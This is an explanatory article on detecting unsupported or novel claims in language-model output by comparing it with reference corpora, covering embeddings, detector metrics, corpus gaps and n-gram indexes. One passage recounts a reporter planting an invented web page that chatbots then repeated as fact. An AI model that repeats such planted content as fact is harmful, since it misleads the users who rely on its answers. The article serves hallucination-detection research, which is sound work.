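# Detecting unsupported and novel claims in AI text by comparison with a reference corpus

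## What it means to check a model's output against a corpus

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes fluent prose whether or not the facts are right. One way to judge that prose without looking inside the model is to compare it with a reference corpus, a body of text such as a country's regulations, a company's manuals or a library of novels. A generated sentence that is very different from everything in the corpus may be fabricated or original, and researchers look for both. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used a single score to look for fabrications about US federal regulations and for writing that was original compared with Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books.

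### Truth, support and novelty

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and it replies, "Jane Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797." Suppose also that the corpus is a short encyclopedia entry that names Austen as the author but gives no date for the manuscript. This example comes from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025). We can ask whether the claim about the date is true, whether the corpus supports it, and whether it is new relative to the corpus. The claim may well be true, but the entry does not support it, and it is new because the entry contains no such claim.

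"Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" is false, the entry contradicts it, and it is as new as the date. A sentence can also be fully supported and still be false. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent twenty minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among tech journalists, citing a championship he had invented. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the page's claims about his skill to their users, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). If the corpus is the open web, those answers were well supported and not new.

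A claim can also be both supported and novel. Suppose a corpus dates *Sense and Sensibility* to 1811 in one place and *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 in another, but never compares them. If a model writes that *Sense and Sensibility* came out first, the corpus implies that claim but doesn't state it anywhere.

A claim is supported, or grounded, when the reference corpus states or implies it. Support therefore depends on the corpus, and adding a biography of Austen may provide support for the 1797 date. Novelty is departure from what the corpus contains, either in wording (lexical novelty) or in meaning (semantic novelty). For example, the French translation of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Kersting and colleagues include among their test books, shares almost no sentences with the English original but adds almost no new ideas.

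*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers on text models that had "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found no agreed meaning for the word. Early work used it for text unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that adds something the article never mentioned, while later work used it for text that is false about the world. The strictest authors, including Kim and colleagues, use it only for errors that a model asserts with confidence. Only 35% of the reviewed papers defined it as a confident or plausible error.

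A corpus can test only for hallucination in the older, source-based sense. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) divides these hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source (Dickens), and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it (1797). Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) even defines a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is correct but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without any basis in its training data. The paper counts this as a failure because the correctness is a coincidence.

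In a corpus check, a hallucination is a generated claim, presented as fact, that the reference text contradicts or fails to support. A contradiction is evidence of error to the extent that the corpus is right, but a claim may lack support only because the corpus is incomplete.

### Working from the text alone

Corpus comparison is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only the text a model produces. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), and white-box methods read the model's internal activations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses this classification. The companies behind the most capable models mostly sell access through a programming interface that takes in text and returns text, so customers cannot run white-box methods on those models. *A Systematic Literature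 Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) counts 34 black-box methods among 50 published ones and gives this restriction as the probable reason they are the majority. Unlike most black-box methods, corpus comparison does not need the model at all, so it also works on text of unknown origin or text that a person wrote.

The best-known black-box alternative is to question the model again and look for agreement. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) drew twenty more answers to the same prompt and checked each sentence of the first answer against them, assuming that a model repeats facts it has learned but varies its guesses. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) used only one extra answer, which they made the model begin with a phrase such as "I am not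 sure but it could be". These methods have the advantage of needing no corpus, but they compare the model only with itself, so they miss errors it makes every time, as both *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) point out.

A corpus can expose that kind of error from a single answer, provided it covers the point. However, the result depends on the corpus. Manakul and colleagues raised this objection to external databases, noting that a fact can be assessed only relative to what the database holds. White-box methods do not depend on a corpus and may detect problems that never appear in the text. Kim and colleagues found internal signals more informative than output-level ones for errors that persisted through every rephrasing of the question. However, Li, Fang and colleagues found that deeper access to the model raises the best attainable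 performance but does not guarantee any gain.

### From corpus to verdict

Most corpus comparisons follow the same steps. Someone chooses the corpus, and a program splits it into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and indexes them for fast lookup. The program then converts the model's output to the same form, finds the nearest stored units, and computes a score from them. Finally, it compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict.

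Kersting and colleagues built a simple version of this check as a baseline for their experiments. They split the 2016 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations into pairs of neighbouring sentences and stored a numerical representation of each pair. When a model answered a question about the regulations, they represented the question and answer in the same way, retrieved the closest pairs and compared the distance with a threshold of 0.20.

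Each step of this baseline can be done differently. The program can count words and names instead of using numerical representations, or it can pass the nearest passages to a second language model, an LLM judge, which decides whether the claim follows from them. It can also score each claim separately rather than the whole sentence. "Jane Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797" contains two claims, one supported and one not, and a single score wouldn't show which is unsupported. A method may also use two thresholds and label scores between them "unsure".

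The numerical representation is an embedding: a list of numbers that stands for a text, produced by a model whose training places texts of similar meaning close together. SONAR, the embedding model that Kersting and colleagues used, turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow from the origin of a space with 1,024 dimensions. The usual measure of how far apart two arrows u and v lie is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

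d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. Arrows in the same direction have distance 0, arrows at right angles have distance 1, and opposite arrows have distance 2.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings is enough to show how the comparison works. The model's output is "A grantee must file a quarterly report", its made-up embedding is (3, 4), and the corpus has three sentences.

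| Corpus sentence | Embedding | Cosine distance from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees shall report every quarter. | (4, 3) | 0.04 |
| Grantees shall keep records for three years. | (5, 0) | 0.40 |
| Utah Lake is popular with boaters. | (−4, 3) | 1.00 |

For the first row, the products sum to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. The first sentence is the nearest neighbour, and the output passes with a threshold of 0.20. Cosine distance depends only on direction. If the output's embedding were (6, 8), twice as long, all three cosine distances would stay the same, but the straight-line distance to the first sentence would grow from about 1.4 to about 5.4.

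The federal regulations from 2000 to 2025 contain about 70 million sentences. Finding the nearest neighbour of one new sentence by comparing it with all of them would take some 70 billion multiplications. Search libraries avoid most of that work by organising the sentence vectors in advance, so that they compare each query with only the part of the collection likely to contain its nearest neighbour. Kersting and colleagues used one such library, FAISS.

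The result is a nearby sentence and a number that measures similarity of meaning as the embedding model represents it. High similarity does not establish support, because "A grantee need not file a quarterly report" would probably also be close to the same corpus sentence.

### Reading the scores

We measure how well such a detector works by comparing its verdicts with the correct labels, but the results can easily mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are unsupported and 20 are supported, and "unsupported" is the positive class, meaning the class the detector should find. One detector flags all 100 answers. A second flags 60 of the 80 unsupported answers and 4 of the 20 supported ones.

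| | Flags everything | Flags selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Unsupported answers missed | 0 | 20 |
| Supported answers flagged | 20 | 4 |
| Supported answers left alone | 0 | 16 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported. Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Specificity is the share of supported answers that the detector does not flag.

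The first detector has the better F1, even though nobody learns anything from it. F1 combines precision and recall, and neither counts the supported answers that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. When most cases are positive, a detector that flags everything therefore gets a high F1, and only its specificity shows that it is useless.

Test sets in which most of the claims are unsupported are common. In one experiment, Kersting and colleagues had a small language model answer questions about the regulations without access to the text. After they set aside the partly supported answers, 714 of the remaining 829 were unsupported or contradicted, so flagging all 829 would give an F1 of 0.93. In the SelfCheckGPT test set, 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. On their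 data a random detector scores 72.96 out of 100, and their token-probability baseline scored 83.21, only about 10 points above chance.

AUROC, the main measure in OpenHalDet, avoids this problem because a lopsided mix of cases does not inflate it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. In the example there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and a detector that ranks 1,360 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.85. The detector that flags everything gives all answers the same score, so every pair is a tie. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. However, AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones no user would choose, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold someone needs.

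Evaluating a detector that may answer "unsure" requires one more number, the decided share (usually called coverage in papers), which is the fraction of cases that get a label. Suppose a third detector decides only 50 of the 100 answers, 40 of them unsupported, and flags 36 of those 40. Its recall on the decided cases is 0.90, but it has caught only 45% of all 80 unsupported answers. Kersting and colleagues calculate recall on decided cases, as is normal for methods that abstain. That is a fair description of the verdicts given, but a reader who wants to know how many fabrications the detector misses needs the recall over all unsupported answers.

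All these measures also treat the labels as correct, so a detector's score reflects its agreement with the labeller, even where the labeller is wrong. Manakul and colleagues had two people label 201 of their sentences. When the choice was only between accurate and inaccurate, the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Kersting and colleagues used a larger language model to label the regulation answers and had people check its work. Li, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for labelling.

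## Choosing the reference corpus

Support and novelty are relative to a corpus, so the meaning of a high score (a large distance from the corpus) depends on the corpus chosen. Researchers use four kinds: a model's own training data, a public corpus that stands in for training data the developer keeps secret, a vetted authority such as a legal code, and an archive of earlier writing.

If nothing in a model's own training data resembles a claim, the model probably guessed or combined facts from separate documents. This check is possible only for models whose training data is public, such as Pythia and OLMo-2. Pythia is a family of models trained entirely on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. OLMo-2's training text contains about four trillion tokens.

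Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses OLMo-2's corpus to check models such as GPT-5-chat, assuming that large web corpora overlap heavily. A high score is weaker evidence for these models, because their training data may contain text that OLMo-2's corpus lacks.

A vetted authority, such as the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rules regardless of what is in the model's training data. If the authority is complete for its subject, a claim's absence from it is strong evidence against the claim. For example, a safety duty that appears nowhere in the code is probably not a duty under federal regulations, though it may still come from a statute or a court ruling.

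When the reference corpus is an archive, a high score suggests originality only relative to that archive. Kersting and colleagues could use *The Type-Writer Girl*, a novel from 1897, as an example of new writing because Project Gutenberg added it after they had collected their books.

### Missing facts

The smallest possible corpus is a single reference answer, which many benchmarks for hallucination detectors use to label their test cases. If the reference answer is just "Jane Austen", any date a model adds counts as unsupported, even if it is correct.

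*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes two rules for labelling hallucinations. The faithfulness rule counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, while the correctness rule counts only contradictions and untrue specifics, such as a wrong date or name.

Valjakka and colleagues compared the output of automatic methods with the labels of a human annotator, who had applied the correctness rule to 900 answers from three small models. Methods that applied the faithfulness rule erred mostly by flagging correct answers. In most cases, LLM judges agreed better with the annotator when they were told to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones.

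Large corpora have gaps too. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things that users had mentioned to chatbots. Wikipedia had no page for 52% of them. The team asked 15 models for a paragraph about each name, split the answers into single claims and checked every claim against up to ten web pages.

For eight of the models, the researchers compared names that had a Wikipedia page with names that did not. A model got credit for a name only if it answered and the web pages supported every claim it made. All eight models did worse on the names without a page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. A name's absence from Wikipedia is therefore a warning sign that a model's claims about it may be unsupported.

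A name's absence from Wikipedia is a poor reason to reject a claim about it. Zhao and colleagues found that web pages supported an average of 92% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers. Even if the pages supported every claim about names with a Wikipedia page, they must have supported about 85% of the claims about the other names to reach that average. A detector that flagged every claim about a name missing from Wikipedia would therefore mostly flag supported claims. This may not hold for the most obscure names, because Zhao and colleagues dropped those for which they found no usable web page.

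Any corpus also lacks information about events after its last update. As Min and colleagues point out, a corpus from 2024 cannot verify a sports result from 2025.

### Real and invented names

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested more directly whether absence from a corpus marks something as unreal. They wanted names that Pythia had never seen, so they asked another model to invent some, such as Australian-sounding names similar to that of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. To check whether the invented names were new, they took samples of 1,000 names, half real and half invented, for each type of fact in their study, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, and counted how often each name appears in the Pile.

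| Part of the Pile | Median count for real names | Median count for invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | 112 to 1,989 | 0 to 2 |
| Validation split | 0 to 2 | 0 |

The ranges cover the different types of fact. In the training split, a typical real name is common and a typical invented one is almost absent. The validation split, a much smaller part of the Pile, barely separates real names from invented ones. Where the median for real names was 0, at least half of those names did not appear. A name's absence therefore suggests that it is invented only if the corpus is large enough that a real name would normally appear.

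Even the training-split result makes the method look better than it is. The real names came from Wikipedia, which is part of the Pile, so they were very likely to appear there. The check does not measure how often a corpus lacks something real but obscure, like the Jeyam Driving School on Zhao and colleagues' list. Some invented names also appeared in the Pile, most often in the group about people and places, probably because a plausible made-up name often belongs to somebody. Srinivas and colleagues give medians rather than an error rate, so a user cannot tell from their result how many names a given cutoff would misclassify.

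An LLM judge that works from memory can make the same mistake. In *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark for creative associations, a judge had no evidence that the musician Rick McPhail existed, so it labelled a claim about him a hallucination. McPhail is real but little known.

### False, contradictory and outdated text

If the corpus contains a false statement, it will support the same statement when a model repeats it. Germain invented his hot-dog championship deliberately, but honest mistakes have the same effect. If enough websites claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, a corpus of web pages will support that claim. When experts disagree, a large corpus usually contains both sides, so it supports whichever one the model picks.

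Even a carefully edited corpus contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches for contradictions and, based on results checked by hand, estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. At least one statement in each contradiction must be false. The estimate doesn't include errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

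Contradictions between sources can change a checker's verdict. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 claims that their checker had marked as unsupported, all from two models that search the web before answering. In 18% of them, the problem was contradictory information online. For example, one web page listed Dongmei Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia as an assistant managing director, and another listed her as a deputy managing director. A checker given only one of these pages will accept the title on that page and reject the other.

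Some contradictions arise because the facts changed. The 2016 edition of the federal regulations mentions an order that closed an area near Utah Lake to target shooting and was due to expire on December 15, 2016. After that date, a claim that the order is in force would still match the text but would be out of date. Kersting and colleagues kept old and new rules apart by building a separate index for each year from 2000 to 2025. The user then has to know which year a question is about, and each index contains much less text than the whole collection.

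### Repeated and machine-written text

Repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the web pages they collected for a name sometimes repeated the same information. If ten websites copy one press release, a program that counts matches will find ten, although there is only one source.

Some subjects also fill far more of a corpus than others. In the federal regulations, Kersting and colleagues found a cluster of 6,155 similar sentences about deadlines for public comments and a cluster of only ten about the effect of geomagnetic storms on the power grid. An invented deadline will therefore nearly always have a close neighbour in the corpus, while a correct statement about geomagnetic storms may have none.

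Text from chatbots can enter a corpus as well. Suppose a model claims that Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, someone publishes the answer, and a web crawler collects the page. The next version of the corpus then supports the claim, and the check is partly comparing the model with itself, as SelfCheckGPT does. In an archive, the same contamination would make a model's ideas look unoriginal because the archive already contains its earlier output. The names that Srinivas and colleagues had a model invent could also enter a corpus if a later crawl collects their test data.

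One way to guard against chatbot text in the reference corpus is to use a corpus that is older than the chatbots. The Pile dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, but that also means it contains nothing about later events.

### Splitting, language and indexing

Sometimes the corpus contains the right passage but the program fails to find it. Zhao and colleagues read all the claims that their checker had marked as unsupported in three models' answers about 50 names. Depending on the model, 19% to 27% of these claims were not mistakes. The search had missed the evidence for 11% to 16% of the claims, and in the remaining false alarms the checker had misjudged the evidence.

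*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the index matters. It split English Wikipedia into 10.5 million chunks and labelled each mention of a person, place or other entity with that entity's number in Wikidata, a public database. Plain text search has trouble with such mentions. For example, the article on the quarterback Josh Allen uses "Buffalo" for both the city and his team, the Buffalo Bills, which it also calls "the team". *LMEnt* resolved these cases with Wikipedia's own links, a program that matches names to entities, and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to.

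They compared this index with ordinary text searches for 1,000 entities, using an LLM to judge whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. The index found more correct chunks for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of text search. Its precision (the share of returned chunks that were correct) stayed at 97% or higher further down the results. Precision fell to 84% for an exact search for the standard name, and to 27% for a search that also included nicknames and ignored capital letters, since a nickname such as "the Queen City" can refer to several places. But a search that leaves out nicknames and abbreviations can miss real mentions. If a claim mentions "NYC" and the corpus has only "New York City", an exact search finds nothing, as Min and colleagues acknowledge.

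Splitting an article into chunks can separate a name from the facts about it. The later part of the Josh Allen article calls him just "Allen", so a search for his full name misses that chunk. Gottesman and colleagues avoided this by labelling whole articles before splitting them, and they made sure no cut fell in the middle of a name. Kersting and colleagues had difficulty detecting paragraph boundaries in the regulations, so they cut the text every five sentences. A cut like this can separate a rule from its exceptions.

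The language of the corpus also matters, because a search for English words will miss the same fact in a French text. A multilingual embedding model such as SONAR should avoid this by placing a sentence and its translation close together. Another solution is to use a corpus in the same language as the output. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) checks Chinese text against Chinese Wikipedia. But the language editions of Wikipedia differ in what they cover, so the same claim could pass in one language and fail in another.

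### Testing a corpus before using it

A user can measure many of these problems in advance by collecting true statements from an independent source, running them through the checker and counting how many it flags. The sample should include obscure subjects. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, for example, divides entities in Chinese Wikipedia into three groups, with cutoffs at 1,000 and 100,000 page views a month, and draws equal numbers from each. Every entity in such a sample has a Wikipedia page, so to find out what Wikipedia leaves out, the user needs names from another source, such as the chatbot conversations that Zhao and colleagues used.

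The user should also plant false statements among the test cases and count how many pass. These are easy to make by changing a date, swapping a name or adding "not" to a true sentence. A language model can write them in bulk, but someone has to check the results. Kersting and colleagues had a model reword regulations, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it, and had to discard about a quarter of its attempts.

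We can use these two tests to estimate what share of the checker's flags will be false alarms in use. Suppose the checker flags 10% of true statements and 80% of false ones, and a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. The checker would flag 95 true claims and 40 false ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

More specific problems need their own test cases. For a legal code, the user can include rules that were valid only in an earlier year and check whether they pass. For an archive, Kersting and colleagues tested foreign translations of indexed books, which should score as familiar, and books that Project Gutenberg added later, which should score as new.

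Finally, the user should read some of the false alarms and look for a supporting passage by hand. If the corpus doesn't contain one, it needs more text. If the passage is there but the search missed it, a larger corpus won't help, and the user should change how the program splits or indexes the text.

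## Counting words and entities in the corpus

The simplest comparison with a corpus is to count how often an output's phrases or names occur in it. Counting needs no embeddings, and the count is exact for the search term. Reading through a trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so the usual solution is an index called a suffix array.

### Finding a phrase in a trillion tokens

A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end. The nine-word corpus "grantees must file reports and states must file plans" has nine suffixes, one starting at each word. The suffix array lists the starting positions of these suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix.

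| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and states must file plans |
| 2 | 8 | file plans |
| 3 | 3 | file reports and states must file plans |
| 4 | 1 | grantees must file reports and states must file plans |
| 5 | 7 | must file plans |
| 6 | 2 | must file reports and states must file plans |
| 7 | 9 | plans |
| 8 | 4 | reports and states must file plans |
| 9 | 6 | states must file plans |

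Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the sorted list. To count "must file", a program only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 5 and 6, so the count is 2. The program finds each one by comparing the phrase alphabetically with the middle row, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating with the remaining half. Doubling the corpus adds one step to each search. With a trillion tokens, finding the first row takes about 40 steps, and finding the last takes about 40 more.

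Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built indexes of this kind for four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Their index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. The index for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open copy of the data recipe behind Meta's first LLaMA models, took up about 10 terabytes of disk and two days to build on one machine. The engine then counts the occurrences of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. A plain table of counts for runs of five tokens would take 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count runs of six.

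### Estimating the next word

The same index can estimate which word comes next. A traditional n-gram language model looks at the last few words, usually up to four, and counts what followed them in the corpus. Liu and colleagues removed the limit. Their ∞-gram model uses s, the longest ending of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

P(next word is w) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

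Suppose the text so far is "all states must file" and the corpus is the nine words above.

| Ending of the text | Count | Followed by "reports" | Followed by "plans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all states must file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| states must file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| must file | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| file | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The longest ending that occurs in the corpus is "states must file", so the model gives "plans" a probability of 1 and "reports" a probability of 0. A model that used only the last two words would give each a probability of one half. The longer context helps here, but the estimate depends on a single example. The probability of 0 means only that "reports" never follows "states must file" in this corpus.

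Liu and colleagues tested the model on human-written documents from the Pile's validation split, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test data. The model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a conventional 5-gram model. Its share rose above 75% when the matching context was at least 15 tokens long.

The ∞-gram model was good at finishing stock phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" once the name had begun, but bad at predicting the first token of a name. This weakness matters for fact-checking because the first token largely decides whether a claim about where someone studied is true.

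### Novelty as unseen wording

N-gram novelty is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus:

novelty(n) = number of n-grams absent from the corpus / number of n-grams in the output

Two sentences, compared with the nine-word corpus, show what this measures. Capital letters don't count.

| Output | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States must file reports | 0 of 3 new | 0 of 2 new | 1 of 1 new |
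| Every state has to submit a plan | 6 of 6 new | 5 of 5 new | 4 of 4 new |

The first sentence is unsupported, because in the corpus grantees file reports and states file plans. Yet all of the sentence's two-word and three-word sequences appear in the corpus. The second sentence restates what the corpus contains, but it scores as completely new at every sequence length. N-gram novelty measures only whether the wording is new, so a paraphrase gets the same score as a new idea.

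Researchers first used the measure to find out how much language models copy. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced a set of tests called RAVEN in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021) and applied it to four early models, including GPT-2. The models' text was less novel than human text in its short word combinations and at least as novel in its larger structures, although the models occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Merrill, Smith and Elazar made a similar comparison for the Pythia models in *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), using a search index borrowed from genetics. They found nearly the reverse, with model text more novel than human text for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones.

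Model size and settings may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that larger models produced slightly longer matches with the training data. Text generated with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, also had longer matches than human text. A novelty score therefore depends partly on the model's size and decoding settings.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets already on the web. The index uses L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that lie outside every matching run of at least L words. It sums L-uniqueness over a range of values of L, so any text already in the corpus scores zero.

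*CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, uses lengths from 5 to 12 and divides the sum by 8, so scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one run of eight words from the corpus and no other match of five words or more. For lengths 5 to 8, 12 of the 20 words are unmatched, so L-uniqueness is 0.6. For lengths 9 to 12, no run matches, so L-uniqueness is 1. The sum is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4, and dividing by 8 gives a score of 0.8.

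The search algorithm in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* avoids checking every possible run of words separately, which would be slow. It slides a window along the text, moving the window's end forward while the words inside still match the corpus and its start forward when they don't. Neither edge moves back, so a text of 500 words needs at most 1,000 lookups.

The original index can also count passages with similar meaning as matches, which would catch some paraphrases. *CreativityPrism* left this out because it took a lot of computation and the results depended heavily on the cosine threshold. Without it, a model could raise its score by replacing words with synonyms.

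Unseen phrases are also common in ordinary writing. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, excluding its books, for the wording of questions from three standard test sets. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21% of the four-token runs and 44% of the five-token runs were missing from the corpus. One of the missing phrases was "asked king to send him". If so many phrases in simple questions are unseen, an unseen phrase in an answer is weak evidence that the model invented something.

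### Tracing an output to its sources

A count doesn't show where the matching text came from or what it was about. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that highlights the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data and displays the documents they occur in. It works for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

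For each position in the answer, the tool first finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs in the training data. This takes only one lookup per position because the suffix array is sorted. Suppose the rest of an answer is "must file taxes", which isn't in the nine-word corpus. It would fall between "must file reports…" and "plans" in the table of suffixes, so the longest match must be with one of those two neighbours, and here it is "must file", from the first.

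The tool then discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive of the rest, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies the frequencies of a run's tokens. A lower product means a more distinctive run, so the measure favors long runs with rare words. For each run, the tool fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

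In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words on web pages that the user could open and assess. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as evidence for the output or as its cause. The phrase "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" could match a list of common mistakes or a wrong option in a quiz, and the match would look just as good as one with a biography. The tool is still useful for checking facts because it shows the context of each match, but a person has to read that context.

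Exact matching also fails when someone changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, which don't change what the program does. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each new name split the match into shorter pieces that also appeared in many unrelated files. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below HST, another tracing method, on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top.

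### Phrase counts as a warning of error

Average counts might help to predict errors even if a single unseen phrase means little. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data they could search. The models answered TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions without a supporting passage, and CoQA questions with one. In the main analysis, any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer counted as a hallucination.

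The researchers counted how often runs of one to five tokens from each question, and of one or two tokens from each answer, appeared in the corpus. They also counted the whole answer and the question's key phrases, which GPT-4o picked out. A second set of features measured how predictable each run was from its opening tokens. For comparison, they used a gray-box signal, the average log-probability the model assigned to its answer's tokens.

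The counts alone were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. In the two sets without a passage, features of the question reached an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. In CoQA, the question's wording did not predict correctness, but answers that were common in the corpus were more often correct. That link weakened when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Log-probability was the best single signal in every set.

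Answers with higher counts were not always more likely to be right, either. Very common answers were often wrong because the model had defaulted to a template. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be real names, and the more common of these were more often right.

The team then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table compares the accuracy of the simplest decision tree they tried with that of a single cutoff on log-probability.

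| Test set | Cutoff on log-probability | Tree with log-probability | Tree with corpus counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are one or two points. On NQ-Open the tree improves by 14 points, but without the counts it was less accurate than the plain cutoff, so the fairer measure is its gain over the cutoff, about 8.5 points. Even that is uncertain, because the cutoff's accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points across the five repetitions. The larger set of features also included the log-probability of the question, which may account for some of the improvement.

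Some of the errors that the counts helped to catch were copied formatting rather than invented facts. On NQ-Open, one branch of a tree isolated 57 wrong answers, and the examples that Zhang and colleagues give from it consist only of "Q:", which the model had copied from the prompt. A one-line filter would remove such answers. Adding phrase counts to token probabilities helped somewhat in this study, but a user who has only the text cannot expect much from the counts alone.

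### Counting pairs of names

Names vary less than other wording. A sentence can say that a person "worked at" a company or "was employed by" it, but the names of the person and the company usually stay the same. Min and colleagues' system, QuCo-RAG, therefore counts entities, such as people, places and films, and uses the counts to decide when a model needs to retrieve documents. Giving a model retrieved documents to work from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

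The system makes its first check before the model writes anything. It extracts the entities from the question and counts how often each appears in OLMo-2's training corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the question and gives the model the top three passages. The reasoning is that models learn facts about rare subjects poorly. Raising the cutoff to ten million changed the share of correct answers by at most half a percentage point.

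The second check runs after each sentence. A small language model turns the sentence into triples, each with a first entity, a relation and a second entity, such as ("Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by", "Sturla Gunnarsson"). The system then counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens in which both entities appear. If the count for any pair is zero, the system searches Wikipedia for the first entity and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence. The search leaves out the second entity because that is the part the model may have invented.

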